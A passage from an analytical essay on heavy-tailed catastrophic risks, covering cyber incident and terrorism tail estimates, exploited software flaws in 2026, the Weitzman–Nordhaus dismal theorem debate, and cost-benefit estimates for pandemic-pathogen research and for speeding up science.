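Henderson and his co-authors wanted to know how often a cyber incident might cost $100 billion or more. Only four incidents from 2020 to 2024 cost about $1 billion or more, too few to fit a curve to. They therefore used a language model to search insurance claims for smaller incidents that harmed at least two organisations. They found more than 150, which they call "cyber kittens". They measured each incident's size by the number of insured victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year.

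A power law passed their goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.524, well above the usual 0.1 threshold. Their α of 1.74 is the exponent of the density curve, so the tail index is 0.74, close to the figure for data breaches. Every tenfold increase in size makes an incident about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal curve fitted slightly better, but not significantly, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

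The biggest incident in their data was a 2023 data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit. They estimate that an incident 100 times as large would happen once in 206 years and cost about $200 billion. They find this reassuring because five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $100 billion each.

The 206-year figure is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. It is less reassuring than it seems, because averaging waiting times makes a danger look rarer than it is. If one version predicts a disaster every 100 years and another every 1,000, the average wait is 550 years, but the average yearly probability is 0.55%, or about one disaster every 180 years.

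The estimate also fits the historical record badly. The fitted curve predicts an incident ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit is counted as a $1 billion loss, nine incidents of that larger size have occurred since 1998, or about one every three years. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that record date from 1998 to 2004. Defences may have improved since, or the five years they studied may have been quiet.

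The limit on the largest possible incident matters here as it does for nuclear accidents. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, as they assume for their worst case, and no incident can exceed $200 billion, the fitted curve implies an expected loss of about $3 billion a year from incidents at least as large as MOVEit. Raising the limit to $2 trillion more than doubles the expected loss, to about $7 billion a year. Their data include accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage as well as attacks, so the tail doesn't reflect deliberate harm alone.

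### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack on record at the time. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) asked whether such an attack was an outlier or could be expected from the record of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007.

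They resampled the data many times, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample and calculated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as those of 2001. A simpler calculation uses a tail index of about 1.4 and the roughly 1,000 attacks that killed ten or more people. Each of these had a chance of about (10/2,749)^1.4, or one in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749, the figure in the data for New York. Over 1,000 attacks, the scale formula gives a 32% chance of at least one that deadly.

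Clauset and Woodard's estimates of the probability of an attack on the scale of 2001 range from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve fitted to the data. The lower estimates come from curves whose tails fall off faster than a power law. Leaving out data after 1998 made little difference, which matters because including the 2001 attacks could have inflated the estimates. An attack on that scale was therefore unlikely but clearly possible given the earlier record.

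Their calculation treats attacks as independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is a strong assumption for terrorism, since groups copy one another's successes and governments respond to them. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks, for instance, so a similar hijacking would now be much harder. The method can show how surprising a past attack was, but its forecasts hold only as long as attackers and defenders improve at roughly the same pace.

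### The share of software flaws that attackers use

By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that, according to VulnCheck, this share has stayed steady.

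If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Cornelißen gives 48,150 recorded flaws for 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 up to 13 November. At 1.4%, about 670 of the 2025 flaws and 1,400 of the 2026 flaws would be exploited. A hospital with the same few technicians as last year would have to find twice as many dangerous flaws among twice as many harmless ones.

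Other counts disagree about whether the share of published flaws that are exploited is steady. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. On those figures, the share fell by a third. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

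Both parts of the fraction are unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows the two counts side by side but deliberately gives no ratio. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without making attacks any more common. Many of the newly recorded flaws had been in the software for years, and finding and fixing them makes people safer, so the total could double while the danger falls.

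The count of exploited flaws is probably too low. VulnCheck saw attackers use eight flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program whose users treat an estimated 200 million patients, but none of the eight was on the US government's list (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). New flaws have also had less time to attract attackers, which may partly explain why only about 1% of the flaws found by AI had been exploited by July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

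Even an accurate figure for the share of flaws exploited would give a flaw in a little-used program the same weight as one in software that runs half the world's hospitals. It would also mislead if attackers' time, rather than the supply of flaws, limited the number of attacks. Suppose attackers have time to use only 700 flaws a year. If the number of recorded flaws doubles, the exploited share halves, even though the number of attacks stays the same. The attackers also have twice as many flaws to choose from. If the damage a flaw allows follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, the worst of these flaws is typically about 59% more damaging than the worst was before.

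## The economics of catastrophe

The calculations so far weight every dollar of harm equally, but a loss hurts more the poorer it leaves people. Losing $1,000 is a nuisance to a family that lives on $50,000 a year and a disaster for one that lives on $2,000. A catastrophe that takes most of what people have is therefore worse than its dollar value suggests.

### Why large losses weigh more

Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into a measure of well-being. The most common one has constant relative risk aversion:

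U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

C is consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. "Constant" means that rich and poor people are equally willing to gamble a given percentage of what they have. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is C^(−η). Economists often set η at 2 or 3. When η is 2, U is −1/C.

Suppose normal consumption is 1. Losing 10% of it lowers a person's utility from −1 to −1.11, and losing 90% lowers it from −1 to −10. Nine people who each lose 10% together lose as much as one person who loses 90%, but the single large loss reduces total utility nine times as much.

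Risks work the same way. A 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption has an expected loss of 0.9%. For a person with an η of 2, it lowers expected utility to −1.09, the same as consuming about 0.917 for certain. That person would therefore give up about 8.3% of consumption to eliminate the risk, which is about nine times the expected loss.

If a good use of a technology adds 1% to a user's consumption and a harmful use takes away 90%, the break-even share of harmful uses is one in 91 when measured in money, but one in 910 when measured in utility.

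This correction matters only when a loss is large compared with what its victims have. The $166 billion cost of Fukushima was about 3% of Japan's yearly output. Spread evenly over the country, the loss would have been only about 3% larger in utility than in money. For a family that lost its house and business, the correction would be very large. For most of the accidents and thefts in the earlier sections, the size of the correction therefore depends on who paid rather than on the total.

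### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what happens to such calculations when a loss could affect everyone and nobody knows how variable the future is. He called his answer the dismal theorem.

His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, net of climate damage, is C. Growth is Y = ln C, so a Y of zero means no change and a Y of −0.69 means consumption halves. The theorem is about expected marginal utility, the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures. This average determines how much present consumption people should give up to provide one more unit later.

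Suppose first that growth follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

expected marginal utility = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

If μ is 0 and η is 2, this is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3, but it is always finite.

Nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which in Weitzman's model stand for scientific and economic studies. These observations can make a large s improbable but can't rule it out. Weitzman shows that the probability of a large s shrinks only as a power of s.

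The forecaster does not know s, the spread of the bell curve that growth follows, so a forecast has to average over every value s might have. The result is a Student t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has tails that fall off like a Pareto tail. The forecast is therefore heavy-tailed even though growth itself follows a bell curve.

Whether expected marginal utility is finite then depends on whether probability falls fast enough to offset the rise in marginal utility. Suppose there are enough data for the probability density to fall as the 30th power of the shortfall in Y. When the shortfall doubles from 10 to 20, the density falls by a factor of about 1.1 billion and marginal utility rises by a factor of 485 million, so their product still falls. When the shortfall doubles again, to 40, the density falls by the same factor, but marginal utility rises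 by a factor of more than 10^17. Marginal utility grows exponentially with the shortfall, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

More data would make the tail fall faster, but no finite amount would be enough to make the expected loss finite. Discounting the future does not help either, because a fixed fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

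Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, separates the theorem into two claims, that not knowing the variance makes the tail heavy and that the heavy tail makes expected marginal utility infinite. He points out that other things could also make the tail heavy, such as climate feedbacks. In a formula Weitzman uses, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 1.2/(1 − g) degrees Celsius, where g is the strength of the feedbacks. The warming is 3°C if g is 0.6, 6°C if it is 0.8 and 12°C if it is 0.9, so modest uncertainty about g produces a long upper tail for warming.

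### A floor under consumption

Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up nearly everything they own to reduce emissions. Weitzman did not recommend this. A shortfall of 10 in Y means living on about one 22,000th of today's consumption, which nobody could survive, so he set a minimum level of consumption, D, and treated anything below it as death.

To set the floor, he borrowed an idea from safety regulation. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, economists say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Weitzman calls the corresponding quantity λ (lambda) and measures it in multiples of yearly consumption. The floor is then

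D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

which is 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. He puts λ at about 100 for an individual life. For civilisation as a whole he thinks it should be much higher, but he does not know how much.

In his model, when η is 2, society would give up a fraction qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of hitting the floor. The table uses a q of 0.5%.

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
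|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ. Weitzman says we can at best hope to estimate λ to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size can change the answer from a third of all consumption to five-sixths of it. By the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, no matter how much data there is.

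Under the formula, λ matters little when q is small enough. If q is one in ten million, even a λ of 10,000 justifies giving up only 0.1% of consumption. The difficulty is greatest for catastrophes that are unlikely, but not extremely unlikely, and Weitzman thought climate change was one. He guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

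### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover most uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) works through these conditions in a simpler model.

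Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level shrinks in proportion to c^α when c is small. Expected marginal utility is then finite if α is greater than η and infinite otherwise. If η is 2, for example, it is finite when α is 3 and infinite when α is 1.5. A heavy tail therefore makes expected marginal utility infinite only if it is heavy enough for the degree of risk aversion. Weitzman gets infinity for every positive η because his heavy tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty much more probable than any tail of the form c^α does.

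The theorem also needs utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this implausible. He imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If a strike would reduce consumption to zero, constant relative risk aversion with an η above 1 tells us to pay, even if the probability of a strike is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate some tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be very expensive. (Whether such tiny probabilities should count at all is a separate dispute.)

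Small changes to either assumption remove the infinity. If warming has a physical upper limit, for example, the tail ends there. Nordhaus derives a limit from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing carbon dioxide with temperature overstates how much warming the gas causes. The overstated figure is about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, so he suggests cutting off the distribution there.

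He also looked for evidence of the tail in economic history. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. The tail of these falls had an α of about 4.2. He concluded that this tail is too thin for the theorem to apply, since an exponent of 3 would require an η of at least 4.

This evidence is weaker than he suggests. The exponents he reports are slopes of a cumulative curve, and for those the threshold for infinite marginal utility is an η of 3, not 4. For falls of more than 70%, he estimates α at only 2.36, with a margin of 0.75. The usual values of η could reach that, although the estimate depends heavily on the collapse of Liberia. National disasters are also a poor guide to a global one, because the rest of the world could still trade with the affected countries and send them aid.

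Another objection is that the theorem includes no policy. A decision should depend only on the part of the tail it can change. If asteroid sizes had an extremely heavy tail but nothing could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids would have no bearing on what we should do.

Finally, Nordhaus argues that societies can learn and correct course. If temperatures rise unexpectedly fast over the next 50 years, governments can cut emissions more sharply then.

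### Weitzman's reply and what each side concedes

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that removing the infinity does not solve the practical problem. Analysts can remove it by capping utility or cutting off a distribution, but the result then depends on where they put the cap or cut. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity "a side show" and says the main issue is that the results are not robust.

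His best example is the damage formula in Nordhaus's own climate model. Extended to 10°C of warming, it gives a loss of 19% of world output. If output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer instead of 55, which is like reducing annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Weitzman acknowledges that the formula was meant for small temperature changes and that no one knows the right one for large changes. Pindyck's simple model puts the loss at 91% for the same warming. A cost-benefit analysis that uses the first formula will find catastrophe unimportant however heavy the tail of possible warming is.

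Weitzman also answers the objection about utility by pointing out that Nordhaus's own models use constant relative risk aversion. If that utility function is unreliable near zero consumption, Nordhaus's results are uncertain too.

Weitzman replies that the climate responds too slowly for it to be safe to wait and learn more. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, about 650 would remain after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. He concedes that nobody knows whether we will learn in time to correct course.

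Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper limits. Nordhaus objected that combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty, just as pooling two surveys gives a smaller margin of error than averaging their separate margins. Weitzman agreed in principle, but said that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models rather than repeated measurements. He would still find the chance of extreme warming disturbing if it were 2% instead of 5%.

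Weitzman concedes that society would not pay an infinite amount, that the theorem needs several conditions to hold at once, and that he cannot say how much more to spend on cutting emissions. Nordhaus concedes that rare events are sometimes extremely important and that the theorem is a useful warning to look for them. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

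Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from questionable assumptions about people with almost nothing to live on. But his criticism doesn't refute Weitzman's more modest claim. As the table for λ shows, the answer still depends on numbers nobody can measure well.

### Bounded welfare

Later work replaced the infinities with limits and tested how much the limits matter. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution for warming with a Pareto one, both set to give roughly a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. In his model, consumption is 1/(1 + T) when warming is T degrees. The table shows expected marginal utility, with η = 2, for different levels of warming at which marginal utility stops rising.

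| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

At the lowest limit, the thin tail justifies the greater effort because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck uses this possibility to argue that a heavy tail does not always justify a stricter policy. But the table also supports Weitzman, because the heavy-tailed result more than triples as the limit rises from 8°C to 50°C.

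Antony Millner (2013) proposed a smoother solution. Conte and Kelly explain that his utility function adds a constant to consumption, so that utility and marginal utility stay finite even at zero consumption. For example, if η is 2 and today's consumption is 1, marginal utility at zero consumption is 121 times today's with a constant of 0.1, and about 10,000 times today's with a constant of 0.01. In Millner's model, the amount worth paying changes fairly little with the constant once the constant exceeds one. Some studies of people's choices imply values far above one, but others imply negative values, for which utility again has no lower limit.

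The other results in Conte and Kelly's survey are just as divided. In one model, preventing all warming is worth giving up 10% of consumption every year if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it can't fall below one ten-millionth of today's level. In another, raising the highest possible warming from 20°C to 50°C leaves the share worth giving up between 3% and 5%. That model assumes that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20%, which is the kind of assumption Weitzman disputes.

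An infinite value for the first unit of protection also need not justify unlimited spending. If people can guarantee some consumption for the future, further sacrifices are worth less because the future is no longer completely destitute. One of the surveyed papers finds that society would then never transfer more than half its consumption. But cutting emissions makes the worst outcomes less likely without guaranteeing anyone's future consumption, so how much to spend depends on how much the cuts reduce the probability of those outcomes.

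Conte and Kelly conclude that no one has established whether the distribution of future consumption has a thin or a heavy tail. Estimates of the climate's sensitivity have become more precise, particularly at the upper end, and in several models governments could learn in time to correct course. Conte and Kelly also argue that the dispute matters less in practice because eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4% of world output in a 2017 version of Nordhaus's model. If a realistic calculation justifies spending at least that much, the policy is the same whether it justifies spending 10% of output or 99%.

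### When several catastrophes threaten

These studies consider climate change by itself. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that considering one threat in isolation can lead to the wrong policy when society faces several large threats.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption is 1 if neither catastrophe happens, 0.5 if one does and 0.25 if both do. People can prevent a catastrophe by giving up a fixed share of consumption in both periods. With an η of 2 and no discounting, welfare is the sum of −1/C over the two periods, where C is consumption.

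If people prevent neither catastrophe, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one for free would raise it to −3. People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to do this, since that would bring welfare back to −3/0.6 = −5. Preventing both would raise welfare to −2, which is worth 60% of consumption. This is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate values, because each further sacrifice is more painful for people who have already given up much of their consumption.

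Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test alone, since 40% is more than 35%. Together they do worse than one:

| Policy | Consumption kept after costs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100% | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65% | −3/0.65 = −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 65% of 65%, or 42% | −2/0.4225 = −4.73 |

The best policy is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. If each project cost less than a third of consumption, it would be best to prevent both.

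The second threat also makes the first one more important. Preventing the first catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption, but it would be worth 33% if there were no second threat. A further loss hurts people more when they already expect to be poor for some other reason.

We also can't just start with the worst threat and work down the list. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest net benefit. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the first, but the best policy is to prevent the other two instead. Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven threats, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. A chart in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows that the best set to prevent depends on how risk-averse people are and how much they value the future.

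These results depend on the projects being large. If each catastrophe in the two-period example took 1% of consumption instead of half, preventing one would be worth about 0.505% and preventing both about 1.005%, which is nearly the sum of the two separate values. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for small projects as long as there aren't too many of them.

### From climate policy to technology

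Most technologies cannot make a whole society destitute, so the dismal theorem does not apply to them. Weitzman says that the great majority of cost-benefit analyses concern limited losses. Losses from crashes or thefts can be heavy-tailed in dollars and still leave national consumption almost unchanged. Their money value is then a good measure of the total harm, apart from the correction for victims who lose most of what they have. A safety rule that costs a tiny fraction of national income can usually be judged without considering every other threat.

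Nordhaus suggests a useful test for the few technologies that might do civilisation-wide damage. He imagines a city deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. It plans first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and then in 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes, which the city knows least about. A regulator can do the same with accidents of increasing size, counting only the harm that a proposed rule would prevent.

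Restricting a technology can also cause heavy-tailed harms. Weitzman admits that he does not know how to weigh the risk of catastrophic climate change against the risks of proposed remedies such as nuclear power. The dismal theorem would count against building reactors if applied only to nuclear accidents, and in favour of them if applied only to warming. It can't be used to choose between the options when both have an infinite expected loss.

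Weitzman gives a reason to treat some possible catastrophes as less serious than others. His list includes pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", but he examines only asteroids and genetically modified crops in any detail. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, so a surprise is unlikely. For crops, he argues that natural selection has already acted on countless mutations and that the traits farmers want rarely help a plant survive in the wild, so a modified crop is unlikely to overrun its wild relatives. This kind of biological argument can justify a limit on the worst case even when the accident record is short, but only for the technology it describes. It would not apply to a laboratory that deliberately selects viruses for their ability to spread.

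## Two cost-benefit calculations for biological research

Nearly all biological research is harmless to the public. The dispute is about experiments that could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) describes these experiments as a very small fraction of the field. One cost-benefit calculation covers only those experiments. The other is about whether science as a whole is still worth speeding up if it will eventually make engineered pandemics easier to cause.

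### Experiments that could start a pandemic

In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes the public alarm that followed and the years of argument over how to oversee such work. In 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind while it assessed their risks.

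In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and calculated, as an example, the expected deaths from one year of such work in one high-containment laboratory.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
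| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The infection rate comes from US records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. The chance of spread comes from simple models of outbreaks, and the share of people infected from past flu pandemics. About 60% of the people known to have caught this type of bird flu died, and the 1% stands for a much weakened version. (The paper prints the low number of deaths as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since its own factors give about 17 million and the final figure of 2,000 requires it. The high factors multiply to 1.6 billion, slightly more than the printed 1.4 billion.)

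On these figures, at least 99.9% of laboratory-years start no pandemic, yet the expected toll of each is at least 2,000 deaths. To be worth funding even at that low end, a year of this work would have to save 2,000 more lives than the best alternative use of the money. Lipsitch and Inglesby insist on that comparison because funders choose between research programmes, not between one experiment and nothing.

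The top of the range is 700 times the bottom, mostly because the death rate among infected people varies 60-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the whole range could be too high, because many of these laboratories take extra precautions, or too low, because some countries have weaker safety standards and the calculation leaves out theft and every harm except deaths.

A second estimate uses data from the laboratories of a US research institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. This gives between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

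### Why Fouchier's estimate is so much lower

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier answered that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. With ten workers, he put the risk at no more than three in a trillion per worker-year, about two billion times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. The table shows the factors that make up this gap and the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised to each in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

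| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts people with access, not hours worked | 175 | Many people with access spend little time inside |
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | No cases on record does not mean no risk |
| Extra equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | The accident record already reflects vaccines |
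| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already reflects prompt treatment |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | Arbitrary, and useless if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus spreads less easily in people | 2 | This undercuts the reason for doing the experiments |

The largest factor comes from the choice of unit, not from any safety measure. The US records cover about 10,000 people a year who had permission to enter, and Fouchier counts each of them as a full year of exposure. Using laboratory-years on both sides shrinks the gap from two billion to about 40 million.

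The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence than Fouchier suggests. By the rule of three, zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Fouchier adds that a decade of these experiments had produced no recorded infection. If six laboratories did the work for all ten years, that shows only that the infection rate was below about 5% per laboratory-year.

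A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplies the effects of his safeguards as though a single mistake could never bypass them all. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control in which staff sent dangerous material out of containment, believing it to be safe. Vaccinating and quarantining staff at the laboratory that sends such material does not protect people at the laboratory that receives it. Fouchier calculates that his five safeguards together reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. But if one infection in a thousand happens where none of them applies, they cannot reduce the total risk more than a thousandfold.

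In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier accepted that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. But he maintained that the risk was negligible and that only a little more than a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety practices.

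His figure is best read as an estimate for one kind of accident in one unusually careful laboratory. A risk of once in 33 billion years is not believable if it also has to cover theft and mislabelled samples. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also doubtful, because it combines the highest chance of spread with the highest death rate.

The US government commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, whose estimate falls between the two. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the chance that an accident in this research anywhere in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Doubling this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplying by four to include work in other countries, gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide.

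Fouchier argues that nature is a much more likely source of the next pandemic, since natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, or about 3% a year. That rate is more than 30 times the upper end of Gryphon's range for accidents, which supports his claim. But the experiments are worth doing only if they reduce the danger from natural pandemics by more than the danger they add, and the comparison doesn't show that they do.

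Nobody has produced an agreed figure for that reduction, which is one reason the commissioned assessment did not end the dispute. Rozell argues that there is no reliable or generally accepted way to value research, and that risk-benefit studies are more useful for finding safer ways to do an experiment than for deciding whether to allow it. The accident data are also poor. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment at Gryphon, called for basic research on laboratory safety.

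The guidance that the White House science office issued after the pause follows both lines of thought. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it must be shown that a project's benefits to society justify its risks and that no equally effective method would be less risky. Each project is judged separately, so the harmlessness of most biology does not count in a dangerous project's favour.

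### Victims nobody can predict

Lipsitch has also written, with Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, about why societies tolerate this kind of risk. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* argues that society tends to take less care to prevent deaths when their yearly number is unpredictable. A country with 1,000 road deaths this year can expect roughly 1,000 next year, although nobody knows who will die. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten million people also amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, but in almost every year no such accident happens.

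According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, small probabilities are hard to estimate, and decision-makers can have rational incentives to neglect them. For example, suppose a laboratory owns $100 million and has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year. But the laboratory can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and on purely financial grounds it would spend no more than that on prevention. By contrast, a factory whose accidents cost $1 million each would have to pay for all of them.

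Compulsory insurance would correct this only up to the maximum the insurer would pay. Regulators have a similar incentive, because an official who ignores a one-in-10,000 risk will almost certainly retire without seeing it happen.

It can be reasonable to protect people more against one risk than another. People can measure and improve the results of road safety spending, whereas an estimate of one in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That uncertainty is a reason to look for better evidence and to prefer precautions that work under several estimates, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

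Teaching people the arithmetic may not change their priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* describes an experiment in which participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of a disaster by its size, using examples such as an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption. The training did not affect how much priority they gave to preventing human extinction. They may have distrusted the small probabilities, or understood the method and rejected it.

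### Whether to speed up science as a whole

Restricting a few dangerous experiments works only if somebody can pick them out in advance. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought that good and bad technologies were too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, the choice is how fast science in general should proceed.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tries to calculate whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The world would lose a year of discoveries, but the pause would also delay by a year the start of what he calls the time of perils, when small groups will be able to engineer deadly viruses. Delay has value because the world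 may change so much in the meantime that the danger never arrives.

He introduces the model with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. An extra year of science exposes both to one more year of danger. If the added chance of dying in that year is d and each life is worth U, the cost is 2dU. Discoveries take decades to spread, so only the grandchild benefits. Higher income makes the grandchild's life 0.125% better, and better health adds another 0.261%. The two sides balance when

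2dU = (0.00125 + 0.00261)U

which gives a d of about 0.19%.

For the income figure, Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. On his scale, a year of healthy life is worth 2 units and a 0.25% rise in income is worth 0.0025 units, so the gain equals 0.125% of a year of healthy life. For health, he credits science with 56% of the growth in world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually.

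The full model covers the world's population and assumes that benefits take 74 years to arrive, 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread. It also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. The break-even point hardly changes. As long as civilisation is not at risk, faster science does more good than harm if it raises everyone's annual chance of dying by less than roughly 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million extra deaths a year at today's population.

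Clancy expresses the return on science as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The May 2024 version of his report gives a multiple of about 70 in its summary and about 60 in its discussion, mainly because the two figures allow for different amounts of danger. The model gives 69 with no time of perils, 68 with the more optimistic forecasts of danger and 48 with the more pessimistic ones. A simpler model, which lets health gains raise population growth permanently, gives 331, 326 and 239 for the same three cases. Clancy prefers the lower set because it fits population forecasts better.

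His summary of an earlier version, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, gave a return of 220 and a break-even point of 0.2% to 0.5%. According to the 2024 report, he has since changed how the model combines health and income, which may explain part of the fall in the return. His estimate changed threefold under the same general method, which is a fair indication of how uncertain it is. The return remains far above 1 in every version that leaves out extinction.

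### What the forecasters disagreed about

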